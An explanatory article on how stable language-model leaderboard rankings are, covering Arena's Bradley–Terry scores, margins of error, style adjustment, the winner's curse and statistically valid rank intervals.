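# How stable are rankings of language models, and what decisions can they support?

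## How language models are ranked and why ranks can change

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer to whatever a user types. Hundreds are available, and people choosing among them often start from a ranking, a table that gives each model a score and a place. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI laboratory uses the best-known of these tables. A model's place in a ranking is a measurement, and like other measurements it would come out somewhat differently if someone repeated it or used a different method.

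### Three kinds of ranking

An arena is a platform where a visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Researchers at UC Berkeley started the best-known one in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Constantin writes that its users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that sets the scores so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. Arena explains that its rankings page lists each model's rank, its score with a ± margin, its number of votes, and its "rank spread", the range of ranks it could hold given the margins.

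A static benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of questions and reports how many each one gets right. One example is CursorBench 4.1, a programming test. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports an accuracy of 65.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 58.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with no margin of error for either.

Language models can also act as judges. Arena ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, partly on how reliably they use the command line, and it publishes a score for each model on its Bash Reliability leaderboard. Until October 2026, fixed rules decided whether a command had failed because of the agent's own mistake, and they sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that a language model now makes this decision based on each command's purpose,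 its outcome and the cause of any error. Many models shifted on the leaderboard when the new judge took over, but Arena changed the scoring formula on the same day, so we cannot tell from the size of the shift how much the judge contributed.

### The Arena text ranking in late November 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena, gave these standings for text requests on 30 November. The word in brackets after a model's name shows how much the model is set to reason before answering. The last column has the place and score IT之家 printed a week earlier.

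| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Place and score on 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | 1, 1527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 2, 1520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 3, 1513 (listed as "High") |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 4, 1511 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 5, 1506 |
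| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 6, 1504 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 8, 1503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 7, 1503 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 9, 1503 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 10, 1501 |

The full Arena (2026) leaderboard had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November, with the same ten scores at the top. Carbon scored seven points higher than Argon, which on Arena's scale means it should win about 51 of every 100 comparisons between them. The models in places 7 to 10 are within two points of each other.

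A model's rank is the number of models with higher scores, plus one, so it can change even when the model and its score do not. In mid-November, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was sixth on Arena's leaderboard with 1503 points. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 then entered above it, moving it to eighth with the same score. Fable 5.2 also had a rounded score of 1503, but Arena gives each model a separate rank. A week later, Fable 5.2's score fell by one point and Opus 4.6 rose to seventh, still with 1503.

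Over a few months the effect is larger. IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5 in first place on 3 August, with a score of 1509 ±6. By the end of November it had dropped to sixth, although it had lost only five points, which is less than the August margin of error. According to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 led the board in late September with 1509. It is now fifth, with 1507. Both models fell in rank mostly because of stronger competition.

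### What could have been different

Take two invented models, A and B, with A just above B. At least six things behind that order could have gone otherwise.

The votes are the most obvious reason ranks can change. If model A has won 52 of 100 comparisons with model B, another hundred visitors might have given B 51 wins. Even if the two models were equally good, a hundred votes without ties would split at least as unevenly as 52 to 48 about three times in four. Similar shifts happen all the time in the real table. On 18 November, Arena (2026) placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 one point above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four days and some 50,000 votes later, Flash was ahead, though both scores rounded to 1498. Neon, then a newcomer, scored 1518 on the 18th and 1513 in the table of the 23rd.

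The test questions matter as much. If a static benchmark has 60 questions on algebra and 40 on law, and A answers 90% of the algebra and 50% of the law correctly, A gets 74 right. B answers 70% of each correctly and gets 70. With 40 questions on algebra and 60 on law, A would get 66 and B would still get 70, so B would rank first although neither model had changed. On Arena the visitors supply the questions. Carbon led Argon by one point on requests about software and IT, compared with seven points on the overall board (Arena, 2026). The mix of questions also changes when the platform changes how it collects votes. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and it noted that these lean towards longer queries, harder requests and coding. New votes on an arena nearly always bring new questions too. AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes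 that in one set of 128,287 arena comparisons, different pairs of models almost never got the same request.

Wording means the instructions and format around a question, which can vary while the question stays the same. Suppose one tester tells models to reply with a single letter, and A gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions right while B gets 72. A second tester asks for an explanation followed by the letter. In six answers, B now puts the letter inside a sentence, where the scoring program fails to find it, and B's score drops to 66.

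Rankings can also change because of randomness in the models themselves. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. If model A always gets the same 70 questions right, while model B always gets 65 right and has an even chance on each of ten more, B can score anywhere from 65 to 75. It might rank above A with 72 in one run and below A with 68 in the next.

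A different judge, human or language model, could also reverse the order. If A writes briefly and B at length, a judge who values detail may prefer B in six cases out of ten, while one who is short of time may prefer A just as often. Some influences on judges are unrelated to the answers. In the votes from converted chats, Arena found a bias towards the model shown on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. It corrected for both biases in its calculation.

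Finally, the order depends on which models and results people submit. Suppose A's developer enters one version, which scores 1503. B's developer tests five versions of equal quality, which by chance score between 1490 and 1510, and publishes the best. B ranks above A, though a version of B picked at random could easily have ranked below A. Developers do test variants on Arena under code names, and a score reaches the public board only if the model meets Arena's policy and the company's own criteria for release.

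### Sample, population and confidence interval

In statistics, a sample is the data collected, and a population is the larger body of data that the sample represents. For the four models in places 7 to 10, the sample is the votes that Arena's visitors have cast on them, ranging from 5,842 for Claude Fable 5.2 to 84,109 for Claude Opus 4.6. The population is all the votes that visitors might have cast on the same models under the same rules. A model's true score is the one Arena would compute from the whole population, and its published score is an estimate of that true score.

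A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. The range is 1500 to 1506 for Opus 4.6, 1494 to 1510 for Fable 5.2, 1497 to 1507 for Fable 5.1 and 1497 to 1505 for Opus 4.7. The usual level is 95%, which means that if the voting were repeated from scratch many times and a new range computed each time, about 95 of every 100 ranges would contain the true score. It does not mean that any particular range has a 95% probability of containing it. All four published scores lie inside all four ranges, so the votes give very little reason to rank any of these models above another. IT之家 notes with its tables that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

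The ranges narrow as models receive more votes. In a December 2025 table of 51,497 votes from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a model from xAI ranked first with a score of 1518 ±33, based on 377 votes. Opus 4.6 has more than two hundred times as many votes as that model, and its margin is ±3.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records cares what its own staff think of the summaries of its own records. Votes from Arena's visitors sample a different population, and collecting more of them would not fix that.

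### Kendall's tau

To say how far two rankings agree, one can go through the models pair by pair. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The same four models held places 7 to 10 in both November tables. On the 23rd the order was Fable 5.2, Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1, Opus 4.7. By the 30th the first two had swapped places and the other two had not moved. Of the six pairs these models form, five kept their order and one reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 on average when they are unrelated.

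Tau weights every pair of models equally. A swap between first and second place lowers it as much as a swap between places 200 and 201, and a swap between two models one point apart lowers it as much as a swap between two with very different scores. Tau also depends heavily on how many models are compared.

### Repeating a procedure and replacing it

A ranking can be stable in two senses, which are often confused. It is repeatable if the order would stay the same when the same people ran the same procedure again, with new votes from the same kind of visitor. It is stable in the second sense if the order would also hold under a different but equally reasonable procedure. A confidence interval usually measures only repeatability. Arena's margin of error, for example, covers chance variation in the votes, but not the effect of changing Arena's rules for what counts as a vote and how to score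 it.

Arena publishes alternative versions of its own table, including a variant of the mid-November table that leaves out tied votes. Carbon scores 1526 ±10 (1516 to 1536) in the default version and 1550 in the version without ties. The second score is far outside the first one's range, but neither is a mistake, because the range does not account for a change of rules. The order changes little, since other leading models gain points too. The top eight stay in place, and three pairs of models switch in places 9 to 13. These three switches give a tau of 0.92 over all thirteen models, but only 0.4 over the five models in places 9 to 13. A high tau for a long table can therefore hide considerable disorder in the part a buyer is looking at.

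A second alternative is to adjust for style. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the early Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for the length of an answer and for its headers, bold type and lists, so that a model gains less from presentation. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 11th in Arena's unadjusted table in late October, with 1491 ±9 on 4,067 votes. In mid-November it was 31st in the default table, which includes the adjustment, with 1480 ±9 on almost the same number of votes. Models that had joined in between took a few of those twenty places, but most of the drop came from the change of method. Ten times as many votes would shrink each margin to about ±3 but would not remove the disagreement between the two methods.

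Which of the two is right depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who publishes model answers directly on a website may care about presentation and prefer the raw votes, while someone who passes the answers to another program doesn't need bold type. The text ranking is a weaker guide for tasks that are less like everyday chat. 杨 reports that Argon, second on text, ranks eleventh on an Arena index of agent tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2, eighth on text, ranks first.

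A ranking can also be highly repeatable and still reward the wrong thing. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's Steerability score for agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. When Arena replaced the formula, it pointed out that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while one that got the task right the first time earned none. More sessions would have made the old score more precise without fixing this flaw.

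## Estimating scores and their margin of error

Arena computes its scores from millions of votes. It began in 2023 with the Elo system, long used to rate chess players, and switched to the Bradley–Terry model at the end of that year.

### Elo ratings

Every model starts with the same rating, say 1000. Before a match between A and B, the system works out A's chance of winning from the two ratings:

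E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating moves according to how far the result differed from that prediction:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The operator chooses the constant K, which caps how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose K is 32 and A wins two of three matches against B. A's rating then depends on when the loss came.

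| Results in order | A after match 1 | A after match 2 | A after match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, A wins, B wins | 1016.0 | 1030.5 | 1011.7 |
| A wins, B wins, A wins | 1016.0 | 998.5 | 1014.7 |
| B wins, A wins, A wins | 984.0 | 1001.5 | 1017.3 |

A loss lowers A's rating more when that rating is high, by 18.8 points after two wins compared with 16 at the start. The order of results can also change the ranking. In the middle row, each model has won once after two matches, but B leads by three points because its win was more recent.

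Elo gives recent matches more influence, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. A released language model usually stays the same, and a platform that stores every vote has no reason to favour the latest ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the early ratings varied considerably. The team tried different values of K, then shuffled the matches into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. This steadied the scores, but the margins of error were too wide because they still reflected the swings of single Elo runs. More votes would not have removed those swings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that a score updated after every match never settles on a final value, though it does adapt if the models or voters change.

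### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, θ, and ignores the order of the votes. The chance that A beats B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

For any proposed set of strengths, one can multiply together the chances that this formula gives to the results that actually occurred. The product is the likelihood:

L = ∏ p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

Each vote has its own p, and y is 1 if the first model won that vote and 0 if it lost. The fitted strengths are the ones that maximize L. For the three matches above, L is p²(1 − p) regardless of their order, and it is largest at p = 2/3.

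In practice this is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is a row of data with one column per model, containing +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The regression finds the coefficients that best predict whether the left-hand model won, and these are the models' strengths. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model therefore gains nothing from beating weak opponents unless it beats them more often than its score predicts.

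Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant puts them on the chess scale. A model that wins two matches out of three against another has odds of two to one and a lead of 120 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives Arena's multiplier as 400, which is correct if the regression uses powers of 10 instead of e. With strengths from the formula above, a multiplier of 400 would make a 400-point lead mean odds of only 2.7 to one. The constant is arbitrary, because only differences between strengths affect the predictions. Arena chose it so that an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, scores 1,114.

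The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues explain that the software enters a decisive vote as two matches with the same result, and a tie as one win and one loss. Ties therefore bring scores closer together. Suppose model A wins 40 comparisons with model B, loses 30 and ties 30. Counting ties as halves gives A 55 wins out of 100 and a lead of 35 points, compared with 40 wins out of 70 and a lead of 50 points if ties are left out.

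### Two routes to a confidence interval

The bootstrap simulates running the vote again. A program draws 50,000 votes at random from a file of 50,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some votes appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It fits the scores to this new file, then repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of a model's thousand scores gives a 95% confidence interval.

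The other route is a formula for the variances and covariances of the strengths:

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the strengths move away from their best values. G measures how widely the results scatter around the predicted chances. Statisticians call V the sandwich covariance because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes exactly and all votes have equal weight, G and H are nearly equal in large samples and V reduces to H⁻¹. When the model is only an approximation, the sandwich still gives a valid interval for the strengths that fit the voters best.

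A score's standard error is the square root of its variance. The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program behind LMArena's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. Its standard error is therefore 3.29 and its margin of error is 6.46, so the interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53.

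In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the bootstrap and the sandwich method on simulated votes and preferred the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. These intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should, whether the simulation had 4 models or 20. However, the simulated votes came from the Bradley–Terry model, so the test checked the calculation, not whether real voters follow the model. Arena says its leaderboard switched from the bootstrap to a formula in July 2025 and that the two methods gave nearly identical intervals.

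### What the margin assumes

In their ordinary form, both methods treat every vote as independent, but votes from the same person are correlated. Someone who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the same models, so a hundred of that person's votes contain less information than one vote each from a hundred people. If every user casts *m* votes and the correlation between two votes by the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 10,000 votes from 1,000 users, ten each, and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 10,000 votes then contain about as much information as 3,600 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 1.7 times the margin an ordinary calculation gives.

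Chiang and colleagues counted about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users, or 2.7 per user. That average can mislead if a few people vote much more than others. If 90 users vote once and ten users vote 50 times, the average user casts about six votes, but the average vote comes from someone who casts about 42. Resampling whole users in the bootstrap, so that each person's votes stay together, corrects for this, as does adding up each user's contributions before computing G. Repeated requests cause a similar problem. Arena limits the number of votes it keeps on the most common requests, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops users whose voting looks statistically abnormal, which checks the quality of voters but doesn't address correlation among the remaining users' votes.

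The margin also assumes that the pool of voters and requests is fixed and that each model's strength doesn't change. In 2023 LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Arena had retired the March version when the June version arrived, so their votes came from different periods. Users may have preferred the March version, but the voters or their requests could also have changed, and the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS put it back online to collect fresh votes, and after 1,000 of them it was still doing well. Differences in hosting can also matter. In September 2025 Arena listed versions of one image model separately because different companies ran them.

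Giving each model a single strength is a simplification, even if the models never change. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. Suppose voters instead split evenly between A and C. No set of strengths can then reproduce all three results, and the best-fitting strengths depend on how many votes each pair receives. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A leads B by 23 points. With the same voter preferences but ten times as many votes on A against C, the lead shrinks to about 3 points.

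Arena does not show all pairs of models equally often. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often than others. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that picks the pairs where one more vote would narrow the intervals most. In their simulations, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the table of win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The reduction was much smaller for the scores themselves, from 17,200 votes with random pairing to 16,400 with the rule.

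To keep such choices from shaping the scores, Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. In the example above, each vote on A against C would count a tenth as much, and A's lead over B would return to 23 points. Arena says that its scores therefore stay unbiased however it chooses pairs. As far as pairing goes, that is a fair claim for large samples, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. The weights do not correct for a change in who was voting when a pair appeared. They also make the scores less precise, and Arena reported wider intervals after it improved its weighting in July 2025.

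The decision to stop collecting votes can also bias a score. Arena lists a public model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has stabilised. With 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the margin of error is still about ±22 points, and a lucky run can look like stability. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the score did not influence when the counting stopped.

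### Richer models of ties and similarity

Counting a tie as half a win loses some information. Two models get equal scores whether they tie on nearly every request or each win half the time, although a user would notice the difference. In the Rao–Kupper model, an older solution, a voter declares a tie when the quality of the two answers seems to differ by less than a threshold. Ameli and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, let the tendency to tie differ from pair to pair. A separate threshold for every pair would be unmanageable, since 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so Ameli and colleagues built the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers attached to the models.

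They also allowed for correlation between models. Two versions of the same model may do well and badly on the same requests, so the difference between them varies less from request to request than the difference between two unrelated models. The stronger version then wins more often than it would against an unrelated model that is weaker by the same amount. The estimated correlations can also be used to group models that perform alike.

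Models with these additions described the votes better than the plain Bradley–Terry model. But predictions for held-out votes showed that the largest tie models overfitted, meaning that they picked up chance patterns in the votes used to fit them. The top ranks were stable across the variants that Ameli and colleagues compared, while lower ranks moved more. The treatment of ties therefore seems to matter less than the adjustment for style when choosing among the top models.

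### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena's style adjustment adds four columns to the regression, one each for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) defines each as a normalised version of

(value for answer A − value for answer B) / (value for answer A + value for answer B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differs from one of 500 by 0.02 on this measure, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The regression then estimates the strengths and the effects of style together:

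p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ·z))

Here z holds the four style differences and γ holds their coefficients. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for this advantage, and the estimated strengths of models that write long answers fall.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the coefficient is per standard deviation, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins 56% of the time, the same rate as a model with a 43-point lead. Of the 20 models in the August 2024 comparison, five kept their rank after the adjustment and ten moved by three places or more.

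| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Some models in that table were tied, so a modest change in score could move a model past several others at once. Even so, a fall of twelve places shows how much a mid-table rank could depend on presentation.

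LMSYS acknowledges that adjusting for length may take away some deserved credit. The regression uses votes on answers as the models happened to write them, and a long answer may be long because it explains its reasoning. The regression cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the extra words. The coefficients also depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Randomised trials that vary length while keeping the content fixed would separate the effect of length from that of content, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

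Operators also have to decide where to apply the adjustment and which factors to include. In August 2025 Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently than in chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing arena whose adjustment also covers how long an answer takes to load.

### A two-point lead in September 2026

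On 7 September 2026, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's text ranking, with a score of 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second, with 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes. With a two-point lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win 50.3% of decisive votes against Opus 4.6 (1/(1 + 10^(−2/400))).

The two margins give a rough margin for the lead. If the errors in the scores are independent, the margin of the difference is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, so the lead could be anything from −4.4 to 8.4 points, and either model could be the stronger one. An exact calculation would also need the covariance between the two scores, which the table does not include.

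How many votes would settle it? Suppose the two models meet head to head and voters cannot choose a tie. A test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

decisive votes, where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Lead in points | Chance of winning | Decisive votes needed |
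|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

For small leads, p exceeds one half by about 0.00144 per point of lead. The formula for n divides by the square of this excess, so n is roughly 947,000 divided by the square of the lead. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. If three in ten comparisons end in a tie, separating the top two models would take about 340,000 comparisons, including ties.

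Arena can also use the two models' votes against other models to estimate the difference between them, but a two-point lead would still be hard to detect. Detecting it with 80% power would require reducing the standard error of the difference from about 3.3 points to 0.7. If precision improved with the square root of the number of votes, both models would need roughly 20 times as many votes as they had.

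The margins in that table shrank more slowly than expected as votes increased. Claude Fable 5.1 had a margin of ±11 from 2,906 votes. Opus 4.6 had 25 times as many votes, which should have cut the margin to about ±2, but it was ±4. One likely reason is that Arena gives less weight to further votes on pairs of models that have already been compared many times.

### The margin on a static benchmark

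If a model gets a share p of *n* questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/*n*)

The standard error formula for a proportion treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar ones. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the 95% margin is ±3.5 points. The formula is unreliable near 100%. A model that answers all the questions on a 50-question test correctly gets a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 94% would also get every question right about 5% of the time. The formula also understates the error when questions share a subject or a source text, because they carry less information than independent questions.

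To compare two models, many people combine the standard errors as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. For two models near 80% on 500 questions, this gives √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. But both models answered the same questions, and hard questions tend to defeat both. Only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference between them. If A alone is right on a share *b* of the questions and B alone on a share *c*, the difference in accuracy is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

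SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

If two models disagree on 10% of 500 questions and are nearly equal overall, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 32% of the questions, which gives √(0.32/500), or the same 2.5 points as treating their scores as independent.

The choice of formula can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 375 of 500 questions correctly and both miss the same 75. Of the other 50, A alone gets 33 right and B alone gets 17 right. A scores 81.6% and B 78.4%, a difference of 3.2 points. With the formula for independent models, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 8.2 points, which includes zero. With the paired formula, it runs from 0.4 to 6.0 points, which excludes zero.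 Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require each model's result on every question, and many published tables give only the totals.

Without those results, one can still check whether a gap is plausible. If one model scores 65% and another 58%, the formula for independent models puts the seven-point gap outside its margin of error only if the benchmark has at least about 370 questions. Fewer might be enough if the models mostly failed on the same questions. Smaller gaps require far more questions. A paired test needs about 7,850 to detect a one-point difference with 80% power between models that disagree on 10% of questions.

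## Turning scores into ranks with valid intervals

A 95% confidence interval for a score is reliable for a model that someone picked before seeing the results. Readers of a ranking usually pick a model afterwards, because it has the highest score. Suppose ten models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, answer separate sets of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The top score is highest only by chance, and on average it is 2.8 points too high. Its interval lies entirely above the true accuracy 22% of the time (1 − 0.975^10), compared with 2.5% for a model picked in advance.

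Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 entries on that sample, and subtracted the winner's full-benchmark score from its score on the sample. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it to 500 tasks. By this estimate, the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Real models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so their errors are partly correlated and the curse is milder than in the ten-model example. Even so, seven of the 13 increases in the top SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. On a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, the estimated excess was 3.9 points.

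Xu and colleagues checked their correction by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winners' first scores were off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7. But even with a corrected score, we need an interval for the winner's rank to judge whether it is the best model.

### Arena's rank spread

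LMArena computes the rank spread of a model M from the models' score intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

M has its best possible rank if its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's true score is at the bottom of its own. It has its worst possible rank in the reverse case.

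Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, computed scores for 45 models from a public file of about 140,000 Arena votes. Take four of them as a complete leaderboard:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1082.7 | 1076.2 to 1089.2 | 1–3 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 1074.1 | 1066.5 to 1081.8 | 1–4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1069.6 | 1061.8 to 1077.3 | 1–4 |
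| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1063.8 | 1057.9 to 1069.7 | 2–4 |

No interval lies entirely above o3's, so o3's best rank is 1. The intervals for Grok 3 and Maverick extend above 1076.2, the lower end of o3's interval, but Flash's does not, so o3's worst rank is 3. Only o3's interval lies entirely above Flash's, so Flash's best rank is 2.

LMArena used to publish only each model's best possible rank. Under that rule, o3, Grok 3 and Maverick would all have ranked first. The rule favoured new models, because a model with few votes has a wide interval that overlaps with those of many stronger models.

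### Overlapping intervals are not ties

The rank spread separates two models only if their intervals do not overlap. If both scores have a standard error of *s*, each interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its score, so the gap between the scores must exceed 3.92*s*. If the errors are also independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*, so the gap must exceed about 2.8 times its own standard error. An ordinary 5% test of one pair requires only 1.96 times. The overlap rule is therefore much stricter for a single pair, and would separate two equally good models about 0.6% of the time rather than 5%.

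However, the rule does not adjust for the number of pairs compared, so the rank spread is conservative on a short leaderboard but too narrow on a long one. If all models are equally good, with independent errors and intervals of equal width, the chance that at least one pair of intervals does not overlap is just under 5% for five models, about 15% for ten and about 77% for 45.

Two models can differ significantly even when their score intervals overlap, though people often read overlap as proof of a tie. The intervals for o3 and Maverick overlap by about one point, from 1076.2 to 1077.3, but o3's lead of 13.1 points is 2.5 times its standard error and would be significant in a test of that pair alone (p = 0.011). LMArena uses an even broader definition of a tie, under which two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition, o3 (ranks 1–3) and Flash (ranks 2–4) are tied,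 although their score intervals do not overlap and o3's lead is 4.2 times its standard error.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove a tie either, since there may be too little data to detect a difference. A chain of such results also doesn't justify putting models in one tied group. Tests may fail to separate o3 from Grok 3, and Grok 3 from Flash, but easily separate o3 from Flash. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for systems that continue a story in text, images and sound, compares all 496 pairs of its 32 systems and explicitly avoids forming tied tiers this way. Its two leaders differ by 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05. To show that two models are practically equal, one first has to decide how large a difference would matter.

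### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A more direct method is to test which models are better than which, then count how many are better or worse than each one. For each pair among the four models, *z* is the lead divided by its standard error. The one-sided p-value is the chance of a lead at least that large if the two models were equally good. Like the earlier margin for a two-point lead, this calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. On a static benchmark, one would use paired differences instead.

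| Comparison | Lead | *z* | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 over Flash | 18.9 | 4.22 | 0.00001 |
| o3 over Maverick | 13.1 | 2.53 | 0.0056 |
| Grok 3 over Flash | 10.3 | 2.10 | 0.018 |
| o3 over Grok 3 | 8.6 | 1.67 | 0.047 |
| Maverick over Flash | 5.7 | 1.15 | 0.125 |
| Grok 3 over Maverick | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.206 |

Each test can produce a false finding, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. This chance is called the family-wise error rate, and Holm's correction keeps it at or below a chosen level α. For *K* tests, the correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*K*, the next with α/(*K* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Every test before that point counts as a finding.

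Suppose *T* of the *K* tests compare models with no real difference in the direction tested. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *T* tests remain, so the threshold is at most α/*T*. The chance that any of the *T* p-values falls that low is at most *T* × α/*T* = α, so the chance that the procedure reports any false difference is also at most α. This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, and they aren't, because every comparison involving o3 uses the same o3 score.

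Neuhof and Benjamini apply the correction to one model at a time. They use half of the 5% to find models that are better than it and half to find models that are worse. With three opponents, the thresholds on each side are 0.025/3 = 0.0083, 0.025/2 = 0.0125 and 0.025.

For o3, the tests of whether each other model is worse give p-values of 0.00001 (Flash), 0.0056 (Maverick) and 0.047 (Grok 3). The first two are below their thresholds and the third is not. Two of the four models are therefore significantly worse than o3, so its worst rank is 4 − 2 = 2. No model scores above it, so its best rank is 1.

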